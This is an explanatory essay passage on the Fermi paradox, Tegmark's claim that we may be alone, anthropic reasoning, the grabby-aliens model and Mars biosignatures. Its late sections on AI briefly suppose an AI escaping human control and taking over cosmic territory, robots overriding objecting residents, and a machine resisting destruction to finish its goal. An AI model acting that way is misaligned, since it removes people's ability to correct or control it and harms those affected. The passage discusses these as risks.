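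These possibilities differ from the case of the thousand quiet civilizations because one cause would silence all of them together. Let L be the probability of seeing nothing for a given value of p, if neighbours would normally be visible. Let s be the probability of a systematic failure that makes the sky look empty whatever p is. The probability of seeing nothing is then

s + (1 − s)L.

The probability of a silent sky can't fall below s, however crowded the galaxy is. If A is the prior probability that we are alone and B is the prior probability of the values that silence would rule out if s were zero, the probability that we are alone becomes A / (1 − (1 − s)B). In the worked example, A is 0.79 and B is 0.09.

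| Prior | Before looking at the sky | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 79% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻³⁰ | 30% | 43% | 41% | 35% |
| Log log, floor about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 58% | 86% | 82% | 69% |

With Tegmark's prior and a very low floor, disagreement about whether we would notice aliens can change the answer by at most eight percentage points. This disagreement matters more when the floor is higher, and most under Lacki's log log prior, which gives a probability of about one third that there are aliens in our galaxy.

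### Counting our own existence as evidence

Tegmark's calculation does not use the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. If p = 10⁻¹⁰ and p = 10⁻²⁰ seemed equally likely at first, the odds become ten billion to one in favour of the higher value, because it produces ten billion times as many civilizations.

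Applied to Tegmark's prior, this rule reverses the conclusion. A log-uniform prior has a density proportional to 1/p, and the self-indication assumption multiplies it by p. The product is flat, so equal intervals of p itself now have equal probability. If the silence of our galaxy caps p at 10⁻⁹, the probability that p lies below 10⁻²¹ is

10⁻²¹ / 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹².

The probability that we are alone in the observable universe has fallen from 87% to about one in a trillion. The missing floor, which caused so much trouble before, no longer matters, since everything below 10⁻²¹ has a negligible share wherever the range ends. The cap now does nearly all the work. About 90% of the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, where the observable universe holds hundreds of billions of civilizations.

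Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, works this out for civilizations that expand from galaxy to galaxy. Olson borrows Tegmark's prior for α, the rate at which such civilizations appear in a given volume of space, and assumes that they all spread at the same speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. The posterior for α is proportional to

(1/α) × α × e^(−αSv³).

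The factor 1/α is Tegmark's prior, and the factor α comes from the self-indication assumption. The exponential is the chance that no expanding civilization has reached our part of space yet, where S is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. For a given α, the chance that no expanding civilization is visible to us is e^(−αS(1 − v³)). Averaged over the posterior, this chance is exactly v³, so the chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³.

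At half the speed of light, that is 87.5%, with seven visible civilizations expected. At 80% of the speed of light it is 49%, and at 90% it is 27%. These results don't depend on S or the ends of the prior. Olson finds this convenient but also suspicious, and names the self-indication assumption as the weakest part of the argument. The results also barely change with new evidence. Even if a survey of the whole sky found no expanding civilization, Olson's formula for expansion at half the speed of light would still predict that such life will eventually occupy about 95% of the universe.

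*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a prior close to that of Sandberg and colleagues. It combines the self-indication assumption with the observation that nobody has reached our galaxy, and simulates expansion at 80% of the speed of light. On average, about 95% of the space that probes leaving Earth now could reach would already be occupied when they arrived. Other civilizations would eventually have taken about 64% of the rest anyway. A commenter who had worked through similar reasoning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted the results to within a few powers of ten, but was less sure of the exact figures.

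The self-indication assumption also magnifies small doubts about the silence. If s is 1%, and p can range up to 1 in the cases where we would miss the signs of other civilizations, the flat distribution gives odds of ten million to one that our galaxy contains other civilizations whose signs we are missing. We could be missing them because civilizations almost never leave home, which would be a bad sign for our own prospects.

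### Why many people reject the rule

Critics illustrate the problem with a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. In Olson's version, the philosopher is so sure that life is plentiful that he goes deep into debt betting on it, despite growing experimental evidence that he is wrong. Putting the chance that we are alone at one in a trillion leads to the same problem. If a survey of the entire observable universe found nobody, with only a one-in-a-million chance of having missed them, a believer in the self-indication assumption would still put the odds at about a million to one that we have company.

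Lacki compares this to the defect of a log-uniform prior with a very low floor. No report of aliens could overcome such a prior, and under the self-indication assumption no evidence that we are alone could be convincing. I don't think the comparison settles whether the assumption is true, since a correct rule could have startling results. But it is a good reason not to treat near-certainty that we are alone, or that we are not, as something learned from observing the sky.

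Lacki's calculations give our existence no weight. In an infinite universe, the probability that someone like us exists is 1 whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so our existence can't favour either value. A defender of the self-indication assumption would answer that the number of such observers matters, or their density in space, rather than whether any exist.

If the universe is finite, our existence is evidence only against values of p so low that even one civilization would be unlikely, as Brewer and colleagues calculated. Lacki adds that even a finite universe might give life endless chances if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and every possible outcome happens in some branch. Tegmark takes both infinite space and many worlds seriously, so he has a natural reason to leave our existence out of the calculation. But neither idea refutes the self-indication assumption,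 and philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use.

### The timing of life on Earth

We also know when life and civilization appeared on Earth. Life began early, perhaps 400 million years after the planet became habitable, and some researchers take this as a sign that life starts easily. But a technological civilization took most of the planet's habitable lifetime to appear.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model that explains both dates without assuming that life arises easily. Evolution has to pass through n "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that researchers use the same mathematics for cancer, which typically needs six or seven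 rare mutations in one cell. Any one cell is very unlikely to collect them all, but about 40% of people develop cancer because each body has some 3 × 10¹³ cells.

On the rare planets that succeed, the n hard steps divide the available time T roughly evenly, and each takes T/(n + 1) on average. Hanson and colleagues put T for Earth at about 5.4 billion years. Estimating n from the 1.1 billion years left before complex life becomes impossible gives about four hard steps, and estimating it from the 0.4 billion years before life began gives about twelve. Their middle estimate is six.

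In the model, the early start of life is only weak evidence that life starts easily. If the origin of life is one of six hard steps, it will happen within the first 400 million years on 37% of the planets that go on to produce a civilization. With three hard steps the figure is 21%. If life starts easily, an early date is almost certain. The early date therefore favours easy life by a factor of between three and five, which is very small compared with the dozens of powers of ten in dispute. Lacki cites a 2012 paper by Spiegel and Turner for the related point that the prior chosen for the rate at which life begins affects whether the early date constrains that rate at all. The date is also evidence only about the origin of life, whereas Tegmark's claim is about civilizations.

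Carter's argument from our late arrival does concern intelligence. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence could have had any order of magnitude, so it would match the lifetime of a star like the Sun only by coincidence. Carter inferred that the typical time is much longer, and that we are here because intelligence happens to evolve much sooner on a few planets. Lacki observes that this in effect uses a log-uniform prior again, this time for how long evolution typically takes.

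Several researchers dispute the inference. Lacki reports suggestions that radiation from exploding stars repeatedly set evolution back, or that an essential step, such as the formation of an ozone layer by sunlight, depended on the Sun. Either could make our arrival late without making intelligence improbable. Accidents early in the history of life, such as which genetic code arose, might also have determined the later course of evolution and how long it took.

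Even if Carter is right, we can't infer from the dates how rare civilizations are. On planets where civilizations arise, a hard step takes the same time on average whether it would normally need a hundred billion years or 10⁵⁰ years. Earth's history may indicate how many hard steps there were, but p depends on how hard they were.

### Are we early?

Hanson and colleagues apply the hard-steps model to the whole universe. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time it stays habitable, so most civilizations should arise around these long-lived stars, most of them far in the future. With six hard steps, fewer than 11% of civilizations would arrive as early as we did, even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion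 years, the figure is below 1%.

Their explanation is that civilizations like ours can only appear before a deadline. Some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent others from arising there. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no one else can appear in empty space as we did, so anyone who finds an empty sky must be early.

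The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. They estimate the second, the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, by treating our own date as typical of the dates when such civilizations start. They infer the third, the expansion speed, from the fact that we see none of these civilizations. If they expanded slowly, their territories should already look larger than the full moon in our sky. If they expand almost as fast as light, we would see them only shortly before they arrived. Light from a civilization a billion light-years away would reach us about 110 million years before a frontier moving at 90% of the speed of light, if we ignore the expansion of space.

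Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, the centres of neighbouring territories are roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. We would meet our nearest neighbours in 200 million to 2 billion years. In *Beware Cosmic Errors*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a middle figure of one grabby civilization per million galaxies.

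This would make Tegmark wrong about the observable universe, which would hold something like a million grabby civilizations, but right that we see nobody because the others are far away. In the worked example, about one planet in 10¹⁵ would produce a grabby civilization. That rate is well inside the range that puts our neighbours in other galaxies, which had a probability of only 13%. Our early date could shift these odds greatly. Suppose it is a hundred times as likely under three of the twelve powers of ten in that range as under any other rate. The probability that we are alone would then drop from 87% to about 20%.

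The model also makes quiet neighbours unlikely. With six hard steps, quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy.

All this depends on treating our date as a random draw from the dates at which civilizations arise. Olson, who used similar reasoning in earlier work, mentions that critics object to expecting us to be typical in time. Aaronson raises a related difficulty. Once grabby civilizations fill space, nearly all experience will probably take place inside them, so the model has to take it as given that ours does not.

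The puzzle is also weaker if small, long-lived stars are poorly suited to life. Their planets may keep one side permanently towards the star, be exposed to violent flares or lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems would have to rule out such stars almost entirely, and that the objection assumes life must follow a path like Earth's. Oceans, for example, would protect life from many of these dangers. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that planets of small stars may also have less living matter or slower-living organisms, which would reduce the chance of success at every hard step. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of success, but if its life progresses at a tenth of the rate, the advantage disappears. Nobody has found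 life on a planet of such a star or shown that it can't exist there.

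## What follows for humanity and for AI if we are alone

Tegmark argues that if no other technological civilization exists in the observable universe, then whether the universe ever fills with conscious life depends on us. In the 2007 essay, he described humanity as at a fork in the road, with technology that will let us either destroy ourselves or "seed our cosmos with life". He doubted we could stay at the fork for more than another century, so he called this century arguably the most significant in the history of our universe.

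In the essay, Tegmark responds to the common feeling that a vast universe makes us insignificant. He argues that if nobody else has telescopes, distant galaxies are beautiful only to us, and only we give them meaning. In *Life 3.0* he adds that without consciousness there can be no happiness, beauty or purpose, so a universe that lost all its conscious beings would be a waste of space.

Tegmark calculated only the chance of another technological civilization. Animals with experiences might still live on many planets. Consciousness would then survive our extinction, though it would stay on those planets unless one of them later produced a civilization. Earth might even produce a second civilization in the roughly billion years it has left for complex life, so a war that killed every human but spared other mammals might not permanently end civilization on Earth.

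The claim about this century depends on how soon we settle other star systems and whether doing so ends the danger. Suppose we run a 10% risk of destroying ourselves in every century until we have settled other star systems, and none after that. If settlement takes one century, all of the risk falls in this one. If it takes ten centuries, our overall chance of survival is 35%, and removing all of this century's risk would raise it only to 39%. Settlement also might not end the danger. Distance would protect colonies from a nuclear war on Earth, but not from a hostile AI that could travel as fast as the colonists did.

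### Why we need not be sure that we are alone

In his February 2014 comment at Centauri Dreams, Tegmark gave a weaker form of the argument. He wrote that because we don't know whether anyone else exists, we shouldn't count on aliens to "keep intelligence going in our universe if we screw up". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, he said that people who expect a Star Trek universe, with other life forms ready to rescue us, give us a false sense of security.

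A simple expected-value calculation shows how little the weak form requires. Let V be the value of what our descendants could build in the region they could fill, and let q be the probability that nobody else would fill that region if we failed. If others would make equally good use of it, the expected loss from our failure is

qV.

If q is 0.9, we stand to lose 90% of V. Someone who thinks Tegmark is very probably wrong, and puts q at 0.1, still stands to lose 10% of V. If V is as large as Tegmark believes, 10% of it is also enormous, so the same precautions make sense.

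The probability q differs from the probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Civilizations that are too far away to reach our region, or that are nearby but never leave home, can't fill it, so q could be high even if many other civilizations exist. Civilizations that have yet to arise lower q, because they could fill our region even if we are alone now.

Others might also use the space better or worse than we would. If W is the value of what they would build, the expected loss from our failure becomes V − (1 − q)W. At q = 0.1, that is 10% of V if they would do as well as us, but 55% of V if they would do half as well. If they would do 20% better, our failure would be a slight gain. Once q is low, the expected loss depends mostly on how well we expect aliens to use the space, which astronomers can't tell us.

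### Objections to the moral

Suppose the nearest expanding civilization is a billion light-years away, roughly the spacing that Hanson and colleagues expect. We could still settle about a million galaxies before meeting it. If we failed to, that civilization would probably settle them somewhat later. Tegmark's moral is weakest in this case, because our failure would mainly change who lives there.

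Even then, some of the loss may remain. In the simulation based on the self-indication assumption, Earth's descendants settled just under 2% of the reachable region that would have stayed empty without them, which is still a huge number of galaxies.

Some decision theories also give us a reason to care more about our choices when civilizations are common. Suppose a thousand civilizations can each fill a thousandth of some region, and each faces the same choice between caution and recklessness. If they all reason as we do, then by choosing caution we in effect choose it for all of them, and the whole region is at stake again. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the others would decide as we do and for the same reasons, and nobody knows how alike civilizations are.

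Infinite space raises a different problem, because it would contain infinitely many other civilizations whatever we do. The total value in existence would be infinite with or without us, so losing us would not reduce it. But a city burning down would not reduce it either, since infinitely many other cities would remain. Most people would conclude that adding up infinite totals is a bad way to judge actions. They can instead compare what the part of space we affect would be like with and without us, and Tegmark's argument is about that part.

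Others reject the premise that the distant future matters so much. Someone who discounts future welfare by 1% a year gives a life 2,000 years from now about two billionths of the weight of a life today, and settling the galaxies would take far longer than that. Someone who thinks we have no duty to create happy people can also see an empty universe as no loss to anyone.

Commenters disagreed about this when a LessWrong user reposted Tegmark's essay. One observed that even people who accept that this century is decisive keep buying the usual status symbols, which implied that they don't care what happens in nearly all of the universe. The commenter found this hard to accept. Another admitted to not caring, and asked why anyone should be loyal to human values if minds with quite different values are going to dominate the universe.

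Nuclear war or a loss of control over AI could kill billions of people alive now, which is reason enough to avoid both, whether or not we are alone. The argument that life's future in the cosmos may depend on us matters most when precautions are expensive. A generation considering only its own interests might refuse to give up decades of economic growth for a small reduction in risk, but it might agree for the sake of a future across a billion galaxies.

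### Where AI comes in

In the 2007 essay, Tegmark proposed that highly advanced life probably comes about in two steps. Natural selection first produces intelligent beings, who then choose to build a more advanced consciousness that can keep improving itself. He expected this kind of life, rather than people in spaceships, to do most of the settling. It could eventually inhabit much of the observable universe because it would be free of the limits of human bodies. The LessWrong user who reposted the essay noted that the fork in the road doesn't depend on such life, since people might settle other star systems by slower means even if AI smarter than humans proved impossible.

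If AI is the likely means of spreading, an AI catastrophe differs from a nuclear one. After a nuclear war that wiped us out, our region would stay empty unless somebody else filled it. An AI that escaped our control and outlived us might fill the region itself and keep others out. Whatever q is, the loss would then be V − A, where A is the value of what the AI builds. Suppose q is 0.1, aliens would have done as well as us, and the AI builds nothing of value. The expected loss would be a tenth of V from extinction by war and all of V from the AI takeover. So someone who believes aliens are plentiful can worry a little less about the far future after a nuclear war, but not after a loss of control over an expanding AI.

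The size of A depends partly on whether the AI is conscious. In the 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation, Tegmark distinguished people who think that anything that acts conscious is conscious from people who think machines never can be. A galaxy full of clever machines would be full of experience on the first view and have none on the second. Tegmark thinks some information processing is conscious and some isn't, and hopes scientists will find an equation that separates them. He said we could build very capable machines before anyone finds it, but we had better solve the problem first if we want the outcome to be good.

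Consciousness alone might not satisfy Tegmark. When asked on Strange Loop, a podcast by the AI company Sana, why he is so biased towards humans over AI models, he answered that he is human and has a one-year-old son. He added that since humans worked out how to build AI, we have a right to some influence over the future it creates. This view favors humans more than the one in his 2007 essay, where he was content for any kind of life to spread as long as it traced back to us. Elon Musk has moved in roughly the opposite direction. He used to warn that humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system). According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk now thinks that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count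 as success for humanity, though he is still concerned about AI safety.

Tegmark connected our being alone to AI most directly in his 2023 conversation with Lex Fridman. TweakTown's *MIT physicist says humans will give birth to an advanced alien civilization* reports that he doubted we would meet intelligent life from elsewhere but expected alien intelligence to visit us quite soon, because we would build it. He called it alien because it would not have evolved, so it need not fear death or care about others. Engineers can produce a far wider range of minds than evolution can. He had explained in 2018 why a lack of fear of death isn't reassuring. A robot sent to buy food for dinner still has a reason to resist a mugger, because it can't cook the dinner if the mugger destroys it.

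In his public warnings, Tegmark still compares AI to aliens but no longer relies on his cosmological argument. The full title of Metacast's *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI as an "alien species" that would replace us. In an October 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Keating, reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), Tegmark called superintelligence a new species because it could preserve its own complexity and copy itself. He asked whether humans would still be in charge of Earth afterwards and, if not, why we should agree to that. His example was robots that want to cover California with data centres and treat residents who object as an obstacle. The reported argument is only about who controls Earth, so it would be just as strong if the galaxy had many civilizations. Leaving out the claim that we are alone is probably wise when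 he addresses the public, most of whom believe in aliens.

### The Great Filter and life on Mars

Our chances of ever filling the region depend on why it is empty. The economist Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for the step between dead matter and a civilization spread across space that almost nothing passes. If that step is behind us, for example at the origin of life, we have already been lucky. If it is ahead, civilizations at our level may be common, but nearly all of them fail to spread.

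Tegmark hopes that the Great Filter, the obstacle that keeps advanced life rare, is behind us. In the 2018 conversation, he said he gets excited every time NASA reports finding no life on Mars, because that suggests the filter was an early step such as the first ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in cells. If life at our level were common, the filter might instead be that civilizations destroy themselves within a century of developing advanced technology. IFLScience's *We Live In A Cold, Dead Universe, Virtually Devoid Of Life* (2026) likewise calls a dead universe the best we can hope for. The hope fits Tegmark's main claim, because a tiny probability of life reaching our level would both leave us alone and put the filter in our past.

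AI does not work well as a filter ahead of us. As a commenter on the reposted essay pointed out, an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would itself be visible to astronomers, so the silence is about as much evidence against runaway AI as against successful civilizations. This argument fails if the AI stays at home or spreads unseen. Tomaswick (2026), in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, describes a paper suggesting that we see no advanced aliens because they have left space exploration to superintelligent AI.

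Verendel and Häggström tested whether finding life elsewhere would be bad news. They took the two chances that make up p, here called r (for primitive life) and s (for primitive life leading to a civilization like ours), and added a third, t, the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the whole observable universe. With N suitable planets, we should expect Nrst visible civilizations. We see none, so at least one of the three chances must be very small. Life on another planet would be evidence that r isn't small, which would make it more likely that s or t is.

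How much it shifts depends on the prior. For 10²² planets, their model gives the following average values of t.

| Prior for r, s and t | After seeing a silent sky | After also finding microbes on one planet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Each log-uniform down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| Log-uniform, with all three equal | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first two priors support Tegmark's reasoning, but the effect is modest. With the even spread, the average value of t was 50% before anyone looked at the sky. The silence lowers it to 3.8%, and finding microbes would halve that. A lifeless Mars would raise the 3.8% only to 3.9%. Finding a civilization at our own level would lower t much further, to below 10⁻¹⁸ under both priors.

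With the third prior, the discovery is good news. Verendel and Häggström suggest that a universe may be generally friendly or generally hostile to complexity, so that success at one stage makes success at the others more likely. Finding microbes then raises our prospects a hundredfold, though only to about one in fifty million. Verendel and Häggström find perfect correlation too extreme, but they prove that the discovery is still good news if the prior includes a small share of the even spread, which makes every combination of r, s and t possible. They still see some appeal in the pessimistic reading and regard any conclusion as highly tentative. Sandberg and colleagues are less worried, because the origin of life may be so rare that we can infer little about our own survival from the lack of signs of other civilizations.

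Evidence from Mars may soon test this. In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from a rock in an ancient river valley beside Jezero Crater. The rover's scientists reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the rock contains organic carbon and small dark-rimmed spots rich in two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. On Earth, microbes often produce these minerals when they feed on organic matter. Lifeless chemistry can produce them too, and NASA calls the find a potential biosignature, meaning it might have a biological origin but needs more study. The sample is still on Mars, and laboratories on Earth could examine it far more thoroughly than the rover can.

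Even proof of past life there would need careful interpretation, because impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth and microbes might have travelled inside one. If Martian life were related to ours, it would show that life can travel between neighbouring planets but reveal almost nothing about how often life begins. Life with a clearly separate origin would count as the discovery in the table. The 2.0% in the first row would barely change if the microbes had died out.
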